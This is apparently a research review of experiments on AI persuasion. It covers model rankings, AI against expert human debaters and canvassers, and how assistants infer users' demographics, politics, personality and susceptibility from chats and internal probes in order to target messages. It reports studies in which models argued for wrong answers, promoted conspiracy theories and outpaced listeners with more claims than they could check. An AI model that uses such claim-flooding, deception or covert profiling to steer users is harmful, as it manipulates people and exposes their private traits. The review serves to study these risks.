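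In the November experiment, each model argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of participants on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The order in August was similar. Claude Sonnet 4 came first, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were mostly in the middle, and Grok 4 was at or near the bottom. The other models' lead over Grok is more certain than the order among them. On the minimum wage in November, for example, Claude's effect was 16.7, GPT-5's 14.5 and Grok's 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4.

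The ranking also depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues gave the models a plain instruction to persuade in half of the conversations and the information prompt from the *Levers* experiments in the other half. Overall, the information prompt gave no advantage. It raised the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 and of Grok 4 from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. With plain instructions, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model in the November experiment. GPT-4.1 had a smaller drop in August, from 17.1 to 12.7, so the GPT-5 result is unlikely to be a fluke.

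To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people changed their views. Challenging the user's position was associated with smaller shifts, and suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest. GPT-5 suggested such actions unusually often when given only the plain prompt. But a model may well suggest signing a petition because the user has already started to agree, so the suggestion would be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. Chen and colleagues therefore treat these associations as exploratory.

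The choice of issues may explain part of the conflict between these findings. The *Levers* experiments covered 707 issues, many of which participants had probably thought little about. Most Americans have heard arguments about the minimum wage, so facts that are new to them may be harder to find. That could explain why the information prompt did not help on average, but not why it nearly halved GPT-5's effect while increasing Claude's. For now, the safest reading is that information density predicted persuasion well among the models of early 2025 but does not do so in general.

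### What this means for forecasts

Persuasive skill can jump between two releases of the same size, so a forecast based only on computing power could miss a large gain. It could also overestimate a model's persuasive skill, since Grok-3 was larger than either release of GPT-4o but much less persuasive than the newer one.

Past jumps in persuasiveness are a poor basis for predicting the next one. The size trend is based on 17 models, but the 3.5-point gain comes from a single comparison between two releases, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused it. Some gains may also be possible only once. A model that already fills its replies with relevant evidence has less to gain from learning to do so, which would fit with commercial models benefiting only a little from the reward model.

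Finding out how persuasive a new model is therefore requires testing it with more than one prompt. The information prompt worked best in the *Levers* experiments, but with GPT-5 it produced about half the effect of a plain instruction to persuade.

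## Whether AI out-persuades skilled humans, and why

An AI's persuasive effect of ten points in ten minutes might be remarkable, or any well-prepared person might be able to match it. To find out, researchers have to give people the same task and compare the results.

### Rough parity until 2025

Early comparisons mostly found little difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. Because the studies used different scales, the meta-analysis converted each difference into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations on average (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale had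 a standard deviation of 30, that would be a lead of 0.6 points.

This average combines very different experiments. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. Chance would account for only about a quarter of the variation between the results, but twelve results were too few to show what caused the rest.

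One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), found a model more persuasive than humans. People took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers chose that answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. Claude's lead was about 10 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers and 3.5 when it argued for right ones, which most people chose anyway. A second model, DeepSeek v3, beat the humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

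Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one per question, which leaves about 4 by the tenth. The decline came from the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, so people may have been learning to distrust it.

The human persuaders in that study were ordinary online workers. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) instead tested Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model in the *Levers* experiments, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 on average score. The people rating the debates found it clearer and more confident than the humans but no more convincing. However, convincing people who are judging a debate is a different task from changing the mind of the person you are talking to.

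### The contest with experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried much harder to find humans who could out-persuade AI. They ran four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human. Nobody told them which it was. The AI was one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and always had the information prompt from the *Levers* experiments.

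| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes, about £8 a conversation | 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, prizes, about £8.50 a conversation | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
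| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The best four persuaders in each group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 lay people who had competed over four rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

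Selection and preparation clearly helped, since the debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as the lay people. The canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners, so long professional experience seems to have helped less, most likely because the canvassers had learned to persuade people face to face and were now typing.

An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two studies. The best human reached 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. Because each person had too few conversations to give a reliable figure, the method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could understate a real outlier. But even without that adjustment, only 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, when chance alone would produce about 16. If there are people who can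 beat these models at this task, they are rare even among champion debaters.

AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among listeners who started out less favourable to the policy, at 8.7 points for those at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for those at the 75th. The upper limit of the scale probably explains part of that difference.

### Donations

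The fourth study measured donations instead of opinions. It used 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, listeners could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6 or 7 pence and the AI raised it by about three times as much, a difference of less than 20 pence per listener. In the firm's real campaign, 22,583 donors gave an average of £36.50 each. Linch argues that the study overstates its result, because success with fractions of a pound may not carry over to larger donations. That seems right, since someone might give away 30 pence of an unexpected bonus because the conversation was pleasant, but few people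 would give £36 for that reason. When the researchers offered listeners a new bonus months later, they could no longer detect an effect.

The study does answer one doubt about the other three, that the AI might only have been good at getting people to move a slider, because here it got them to part with a small amount of money.

### Slowing the AI down

To learn why AI won, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides. First they coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their conversations had shifted the listener's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in a past conversation.

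After this, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 1.6 (54%) more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

The other approach was to slow the AI down and shorten its replies. In the first study, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to produce a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37.

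The listeners' ratings fit an information-based explanation. When the AI had to be brief and slow, ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much the listener had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much.

Across the human and AI conditions in the first two studies, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After accounting for this, the researchers found no reliable difference between AI and humans. Packing in facts had also worked well for models in the *Levers* experiments. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that nobody knew why facts made chatbots more persuasive but not humans. In the contest, however, the human groups that made more claims were more persuasive.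 But there were only four human groups, and they also differed in skill and preparation.

A rough calculation shows how far the number of claims can explain the results. Slowing the AI down cost it 4.2 points and cut its claims by a factor of about three. If the effect depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, then

- points per doubling of claims: 4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) = 2.6
- expected gain from coaching: log₂(1.54) × 2.6 = 1.6

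The coached debaters' actual gain of 1.0 is compatible with that. They may have improved so little because a person typing cannot add many more claims.

The calculation is less accurate when comparing the debaters with the slowed-down AI. The debaters' increase of 1.6 claims was 54%, so they went from about 3 claims per conversation to 4.6. The slowed-down AI made 12, so it should have beaten them by about 3.6 points, but it only tied. The debaters were more persuasive per claim, so they must have been doing something else well, such as choosing better arguments or responding to what the listener had said.

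The handicap also changed the length of the messages, the wait between them and the number of claims all at once. It raised listeners' ratings of the AI's human-likeness by 7.5 points, which could itself have affected how persuasive it was. In the studies in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion with a language model that some believed was a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. Listeners in the contest may have guessed that a partner who wrote quickly and at length was an AI, and stopped resisting for the same reason. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask them what they had guessed.

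### Why more claims might persuade

Even if the number of claims is what matters, there are at least three possible reasons why, and the contest's data cannot separate them.

Listeners may be weighing the claims. Someone who hears 37 reasons to raise the pension age has more to go on than someone who hears 5, and a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to them. If listeners are persuaded this way, they will end up better informed as long as the claims are true.

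Or they may take the amount of text as a sign that their partner knows the subject, and defer without weighing much of what it says. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar about their quiz, where Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14. But their analysis linked Claude's lead more closely to its use of words like "completely" and "definitely" than to its length. They treat that finding with caution, and DeepSeek's result weakens it, since DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but persuaded people less.

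A third possibility is that a listener can't answer so many points at once. A person who could rebut any one of a message's seven claims may rebut only two and feel that they have lost the argument.

In the *Levers* experiments, prompting models to cite other people's views led them to make many more claims but didn't make them more persuasive. This is some evidence against the second and third explanations, because if the number of claims impressed or overwhelmed people regardless of what the claims were about, this prompt should have made the models more persuasive too. But the number of claims might matter only when the claims are relevant, in which case all three explanations remain possible. An experiment could test the explanations by fixing the number of claims and varying their quality, or by giving listeners unlimited time to reply to each claim separately.

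The reason for the AI's advantage affects whether to call it persuasion or manipulation. It is fairly innocent for an AI to win by giving people more reasons than a human has time to type. But if it makes more claims than people can check, it bypasses their judgement, even if every claim is true.

Whether AI's lead comes from the volume of its claims also affects how much further the lead can grow. A conversation in the contest typically lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims is one every 23 seconds, and the listener has to read them and write replies in the same time. Doubling the number again would mean one every 11 seconds. If the lead does come from volume, AI may be close to the limit of what people can read, and future gains would have to come from better claims.

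### Listeners rarely notice false claims

If listeners weigh what they hear, their protection depends on telling true claims from false ones. In the contest, they almost completely failed to do so. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but the correlation between the accuracy of a partner's claims and listeners' judgments of them was only 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

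Experiments on other subjects give similar results, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to topics like pensions, where few people know the statistics. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that debunked it, and came away with more trust in AI. However, debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief, so truth had some advantage.

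People are better at resisting an AI's wrong arguments when they can check its answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants five conversations about questions of physics, probability, logic and fact, each with one correct answer. Some participants talked to a model that always argued for the wrong answer, and some to one that always argued for the right answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned quickly, and the wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the right one. When they did not see the answers, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, and the right one did no better, at 38%.

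Knowing the answer already has a similar effect. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, some participants stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, so they presumably noticed that it was misleading them. Afterwards, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no detectable difference.

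So people can learn to distrust an AI if something reveals its mistakes. A quiz reveals them within minutes. But if an assistant gives a nurse the wrong starting salary for a software developer, she may find out a year later, if at all. If it misleads her about whether she would enjoy the work, she may never get a clear correction.

### How far "expert" stretches

The people who lost to AI in this contest were experts by ordinary standards, but the setting was unfamiliar to them. They had to persuade by text, on a platform that blocked copying and pasting and prevented them from typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers needed these restrictions to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, but a professional working online would normally have prepared passages ready to paste.

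Speech would change the balance more. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater could say in about 20 seconds a message that took 95 seconds of reading, thinking and typing. The AI's 294-word replies would take about two minutes to speak, and few listeners would sit through them. The AI tied with humans when it was held to their length and speed, so its lead might be much smaller in a spoken conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note some evidence that a human presence might not help much. Political messages are only slightly more persuasive in video than in text, and adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

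The best evidence from real phone calls favours humans. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls to borrowers who had fallen behind on consumer loans. AI callers were substantially worse than human callers at getting people to pay. Handing the calls over to humans after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers an AI had called first had still repaid slightly less of the original debt. These calls must date from early 2024 or before, so a current model might well do better. Still, the calls combined professionals, speech and a sum that the borrower would miss, which the contest never did.

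The contest also left out salespeople, negotiators, therapists and diplomats, who influence people over weeks by finding out what they want and choosing when to press. Debaters and canvassers, by contrast, are good at making a case to someone they will never meet again. Linch gives more weight to such real-world skills than to experiments, and places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined. This is a personal judgement based partly on how little AI persuasion Linch sees in the world, which could also be because people have rarely tried it. Still, it shows that how AI compares with humans depends heavily on which tasks count as persuasion, which also matters for forecasts of superhuman persuasion.

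The listeners were also unusual because Hackenburg and colleagues paid them about £12 an hour. An advantage that comes from volume helps less with an unpaid audience that skims.

Finally, every persuader in the contest was a stranger to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. Nobody has tested whether an AI could talk the nurse out of retraining if her sister were arguing the other side. But an assistant she has used every day for two years isn't quite a stranger either, and it may have learned a good deal about her.

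## What an assistant can infer about a user from conversation

An assistant's user model is whatever it has stored or inferred about a particular user, in text or in its internal activity. The simplest user model is a list of stated facts. If a nurse mentions that she works nights and has two children, an assistant with a memory feature can save both as text and reread them before later replies.

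A model can also infer and record things the user never said. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to list a user's habits, background, goals and communication style, with a reason and a confidence score for each. Something the user stated outright scores at least 0.9, and a speculative guess scores below 0.3.

A written profile can change with every message. David, Meidan and colleagues (2025), in *ProfiLLM*, built a system that estimates how much users know about computers, on a scale from 1 to 5. After each message it computes

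new score = α × score of the latest message + (1 − α) × old score,

where α shrinks as messages accumulate, so that later messages change the profile less. A user who asks how to decrypt files locked by a particular strain of ransomware might get a 5 for that message, and one who writes that the computer wants money for the files might get a 2. The first message removed 55 to 65% of the error in the profile. But the 263 users were characters played by language models, and the researchers had discarded conversations in which a character's phrasing did not fit its assigned knowledge. Real people are less consistent.

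A user model may also exist only in the numbers a language model computes while reading a conversation. Researchers use simple classifiers called linear probes to look for it in those numbers.

Demographics, such as age and gender, should be the easiest for an assistant to infer from conversation, followed by personality, then beliefs and values. A user's susceptibility to particular kinds of message is the hardest to infer and the most useful to a persuader.

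### Demographics and the base rate

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) first raised the worry that language models could work out private facts from ordinary writing. It showed that models could infer personal attributes from public Reddit posts almost as well as human readers, at a fraction of the cost and time.

Conversations with an assistant are often longer and more private than Reddit posts. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that explicitly stated details such as the user's age, gender or religion, then had Llama 3.3 70B guess each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

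The model correctly identified 89% of the men and 50% of the women. How impressive that is depends on the base rate, meaning how common each answer is among the people tested. Of the 1,057 users, 697 were men, so the share of correct guesses is

- always guessing "man": 697 ÷ 1,057 = 66%
- the model: (0.89 × 697 + 0.50 × 360) ÷ 1,057 = 76%

The model was therefore 10 percentage points more accurate with the histories than a guess that ignores them. Raw accuracy is even more misleading for rare groups. Only 59 users were 45 or older, and the model identified none of them, yet guessing "under 45" for everyone would be right 94% of the time.

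To allow for this, Zaman and Garimella report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. The F1 score for a group combines precision (the share of guesses of that group that are right) with recall (the share of the group that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The table gives the average across groups, weighted by their size.

| Attribute | Always the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
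|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model did best at inferring country, partly because most Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. It did only slightly better than a conventional classifier at inferring age.

Many of the model's mistakes followed stereotypes. In a sample of 600 of its explanations, Zaman and Garimella found that it inferred that users were male from technical topics, Western from technical skill, American from fluent English and young from contemporary interests. If the nurse asked detailed questions about Python, this model might infer that the user was a young man.

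An assistant in real use has more information, because the messages that reveal personal details have not been removed. In the full histories, 34.5% of 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work or education, so an assistant rarely needs to infer a user's occupation.

For comparison, 212 of the Indian users also donated their Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT histories gave the best guesses of age, education and voting preference. YouTube searches were better than chats for religion (0.83 against 0.71), and Google searches were better for income (0.62 against 0.56) and slightly better for gender (0.90 against 0.88). The gender scores are high partly because 174 of these users were men, so always guessing "man" would have scored 0.74. The chats were about as revealing as the search records that technology companies have held for years.

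A single conversation reveals much less than a whole history. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6, a leading model, guess seven attributes of the user from each of 7,481 real conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two attributes, gender (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.50) and English proficiency (0.70 against 0.59). On education it scored 0.33, against 0.60 for always guessing the most common answer.

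The amount of text probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The ChatGPT histories averaged about a thousand messages. For most users whose gender or country the model got right, its guess had settled within the first 5% of the history, which is still about 50 messages on average.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes a conversation, it produces long lists of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on. A linear probe multiplies each number in one list by a weight and adds up the results:

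score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

A positive score might mean "woman" and a negative one "man". Researchers choose the weights using conversations with users whose gender is known, then test the probe on new conversations. If the probe works, the information is present in the model's activity, though the model may never mention it or use it.

Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and social class from a Llama 2 model's internal activity with 94 to 98% accuracy. They took this as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user. Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that a classifier that only counted words and letter sequences, without any language model, reached 92 to 98% on the same conversations. The probe scores therefore can't show that the model inferred anything beyond what the vocabulary reveals. Language models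 wrote these conversations while playing users of a given age or class, which probably made the vocabulary unusually revealing.

Probes do worse on real conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on two smaller models, and the best scores were around 0.7 for choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing would score about 0.5.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect what a model believes about its user, whether or not the belief is true. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation and trained probes to predict their answers. Probes trained on prompts with an obvious clue scored at least 0.98 on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations reached about 0.7.

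The researchers also tested whether the model's beliefs about the user affect what it does. They compressed the model's activity into 128 numbers that captured those beliefs, changed the numbers and put them back into the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the targeted belief in 78% of attempts, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. Such edits could change which film a model recommended or whether it refused a harmful request. A model's beliefs about a user can therefore affect its responses, even when those beliefs are wrong.

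### Personality

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested whether models could infer these traits from 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They had three models predict each person's answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire.

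The highest correlation for any item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", so even the best predictions accounted for about 7% of the differences between people. One model gave the exact answer to "is reserved" for 62% of participants, but for most items the models' agreement with people's answers was barely above chance. Repeating the predictions gave nearly the same results, so a model's predictions about someone's personality can be consistent but inaccurate.

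A chatbot that asks suitable questions may do better. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people completed 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One question was whether they would rather call a friend or be alone after an exhausting day. Correlations between the model's scores and those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. These figures are rough because the sample was so small, and the 95% interval around 0.38 runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. Participants rated the chatbot's and questionnaire's profiles as equally accurate, but people readily accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves.

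The two studies used different models and questionnaires as well as different questions, so they don't prove that asking works better than listening. That explanation is plausible, though, and an assistant helping the nurse choose a career would have good reason to ask how she likes to spend her time.

### Beliefs and values

Writing that has nothing to do with politics can reveal a person's political views, because tastes in cars, drinks and music correlate with those views. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two models could reliably identify people's political alignment from forum posts that were not explicitly political. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users revealed their views over seven turns, and the assistants then placed the users on a political scale from 0 to 10. The assistants treated a user's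 statements about one issue as signs of a general political identity.

Scripted users state their views more clearly than most people do. In the donated ChatGPT histories, voting preference was among the hardest attributes to infer, with an F1 of 0.52. An assistant may still act on a guess about a user's politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adapted its answers to political views that a persona implied but never stated.

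*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence about beliefs. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer survey questions as that person would.

These interview-based agents are known for reproducing 85% of people's answers, which is how Matšenas and colleagues describe the result. But the 85% is a ratio, as *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) correctly states. People asked the same questions two weeks later do not always repeat their own answers, so the 85% is the agents' accuracy divided by people's own consistency. The current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives the underlying figures for 150 questions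 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The last column divides each one by 79.5%:

| Source of the answer | Matches the person's answer | Share of own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
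| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 75% on the measure behind the 85% figure. The interview adds about 10 percentage points of raw accuracy, which is half of the gap between that baseline and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. This is a real gain in knowledge of the individual, and demographics provided almost none of it.

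The model was also nearly as accurate with much less than the full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 of an average 6,500 words, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. The nurse could easily type that much in a few conversations about her career. However, the interviewer asked about childhood, family, work and politics, and 1,300 words about spreadsheet formulas would reveal much less.

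In this study, the interviews helped less with inferring personality than with inferring beliefs. On a scale from 1 to 5, assigning everyone the average score for each trait gave an error of 0.65 points, and using the interview reduced it to 0.57. When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, their answers differed from their original ones by 0.30 points.

Knowing people's opinions did not help predict what they did with money. Participants also played five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Models given the interviews predicted these choices no better than guessing the average choice for everyone.

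### Why susceptibility is harder

To persuade the nurse, an assistant needs to know which message would move her most. Suppose it shows her developers' salaries and she then rates retraining at 60. If she would have rated it 55 without the conversation, the salaries raised her rating by 5 points. If she would have rated it 64 after a story about a colleague who retrained, the story would have been the better choice. The assistant can check a guess about her age by asking her, but nobody can observe the ratings she would have given without the conversation or after a different one. Telling her the story afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because she has already seen the salaries.

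Experiments get around this by comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups. They can also show that one kind of person responds more than another, but that takes far more data. Suppose that N people are split evenly between treatment and control, and that their ratings have a standard deviation of σ. Then the standard errors are

- for the average effect: 2σ ÷ √N
- for the difference in effect between two halves of the sample, such as younger and older people: 4σ ÷ √N

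If that difference is half the size of the average effect, a study needs 16 times as many people to detect it equally reliably. Even then, the result is an average for younger people, and the nurse may be an exception.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect enough data to learn how they respond to different messages if it randomly varied what its assistant said and measured the results. It could even learn what works on one person when she faces the same choice repeatedly, by testing which kind of reminder gets her to exercise, for example. It could not run repeated tests like this on a decision she rarely makes, such as changing careers.

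Another approach is to simulate the person and try each message on the simulation. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both their participants and simulations of them. The simulations were good at predicting which experiments had larger effects, but they exaggerated the size of the effects by a median of 8.2-fold when based on demographics and 4.9-fold when based on interviews and surveys. These results are for average effects across the whole sample, so they do not show whether a simulation can predict who will respond most.

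### Persuadability over several turns

Most experiments measure opinion only before and after a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, also asked participants for their opinion after each message from GPT-5, usually over four turns. They sorted 84 participants' opinion paths into two groups. In one group, 44 people moved only about 4 points on average. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back.

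About half of the participants shifted their views, but each had only one conversation, so those who shifted may have had a topic they did not feel strongly about. To show that persuadability is a stable trait, and that about half of people have it, a study would need to test the same people on several topics.

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated listener whose opinion depends on a small network of related beliefs. For example, its view on whether social media makes people stupid might depend partly on whether it believes short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate claims, and each claim raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs it relates to. Those changes then shift the main opinion.

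Another language model scored this listener 81 out of 100 for how human-like it was, and real participants 80. An ordinary language model playing the listener scored 65 and could be persuaded by someone who just repeated the claim. However, the simulated listener was hardly better than the ordinary model at predicting how real people's beliefs would change, with an average error of 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145. Moore and colleagues call their findings provisional.

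The researchers also decided in advance whether each simulated listener would respond most to logic, emotion or authority. An assistant would have to infer this from the conversation, and none of these studies shows that it can.

### More memory, more data and better models

Longer memory should help most with attributes that show up only gradually. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Gemini 2.0 Flash could guess the attributes of 891 Australian Facebook users from the ads they saw. Giving the model a user's whole record instead of one browsing session raised accuracy from 59% to 75% for gender, from 20% to 41% for age bracket and from 35% to 40% for party preference. Guesses about income did not improve. The gain for gender is smaller than it looks, because always guessing the more common gender in the sample would have been right about 64% of the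 time.

The ChatGPT histories show a similar pattern. Correct guesses of gender and country usually settled early, while correct guesses of age typically took 70% of a user's history to settle. Users kept stating facts about themselves throughout, and the first half of a history contained only 52% of the messages with personal information. So an assistant with a long memory would keep learning about the nurse's life well after its guesses about her demographics stopped improving.

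Connecting an assistant to a user's other accounts should also help it infer more, since searches and chats are good at revealing different things. But Zaman and Garimella tested each kind of record separately, so the benefit of combining them is unknown.

More capable models aren't always better at inferring users' traits. On 100 sessions of Facebook advertisements, GPT-5 identified the user's gender 76% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o, but was no better at identifying party preference (25% against 26%). If the advertisements contain little information about someone's politics, a more capable model can't extract more of it.

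Training on other people's responses may help more. A smaller open model matched people's survey answers 69.0% of the time. After Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' interviews and answers to the same questions, its accuracy rose to 75.2%, higher than Claude Opus 5.5's.

A developer could apply the same method to susceptibility by training on how earlier users responded to persuasion. The reward model in the *Levers* experiments came close, since it chose replies based partly on what the listener had said so far. But it may have made the Llama models more persuasive only by picking replies that would have worked better on anyone.

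## Whether knowing the person makes persuasion stronger

Knowledge about a user makes an assistant more influential only if it helps the assistant write a more persuasive message than it otherwise would have. Researchers have tested for this effect in debates, advertisements, donation appeals and political conversations, and their results seem to conflict.

### What targeting can gain

Targeting here means choosing the message to suit the recipient. (A model might also learn to single out vulnerable users, but that is a choice of whom to press.) The gain from targeting is

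average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them − average effect of the best single message.

Suppose that there are two equally common kinds of user, and that a persuader has two arguments:

| | Argument A | Argument B |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of user | 12 points | 8 points |
| Second kind of user | 8 points | 11 points |
| Average | 10 points | 9.5 points |

A persuader that knows nothing about its users should give everyone argument A, for an average of 10 points. One that always recognises the kind of user gets 12 points from the first kind and 11 from the second, an average of 11.5. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 1.5 points. If the persuader guesses correctly only 70% of the time, it gets

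- from the first kind: 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 = 10.8
- from the second kind: 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 8 = 10.1
- on average: 10.45

The gain has shrunk to 0.45 points. If the guesses are right less than 57% of the time, acting on them is worse than giving everyone argument A.

The gain also disappears if the same argument works best on everyone. Suppose argument B moved the second kind of user by 7 points instead of 11. Argument A would then be the better choice for both kinds, so telling them apart would not help, even though the first kind is easier to persuade.

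### Studies that found a gain

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personalisation makes persuasion stronger. In the study, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use this information to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

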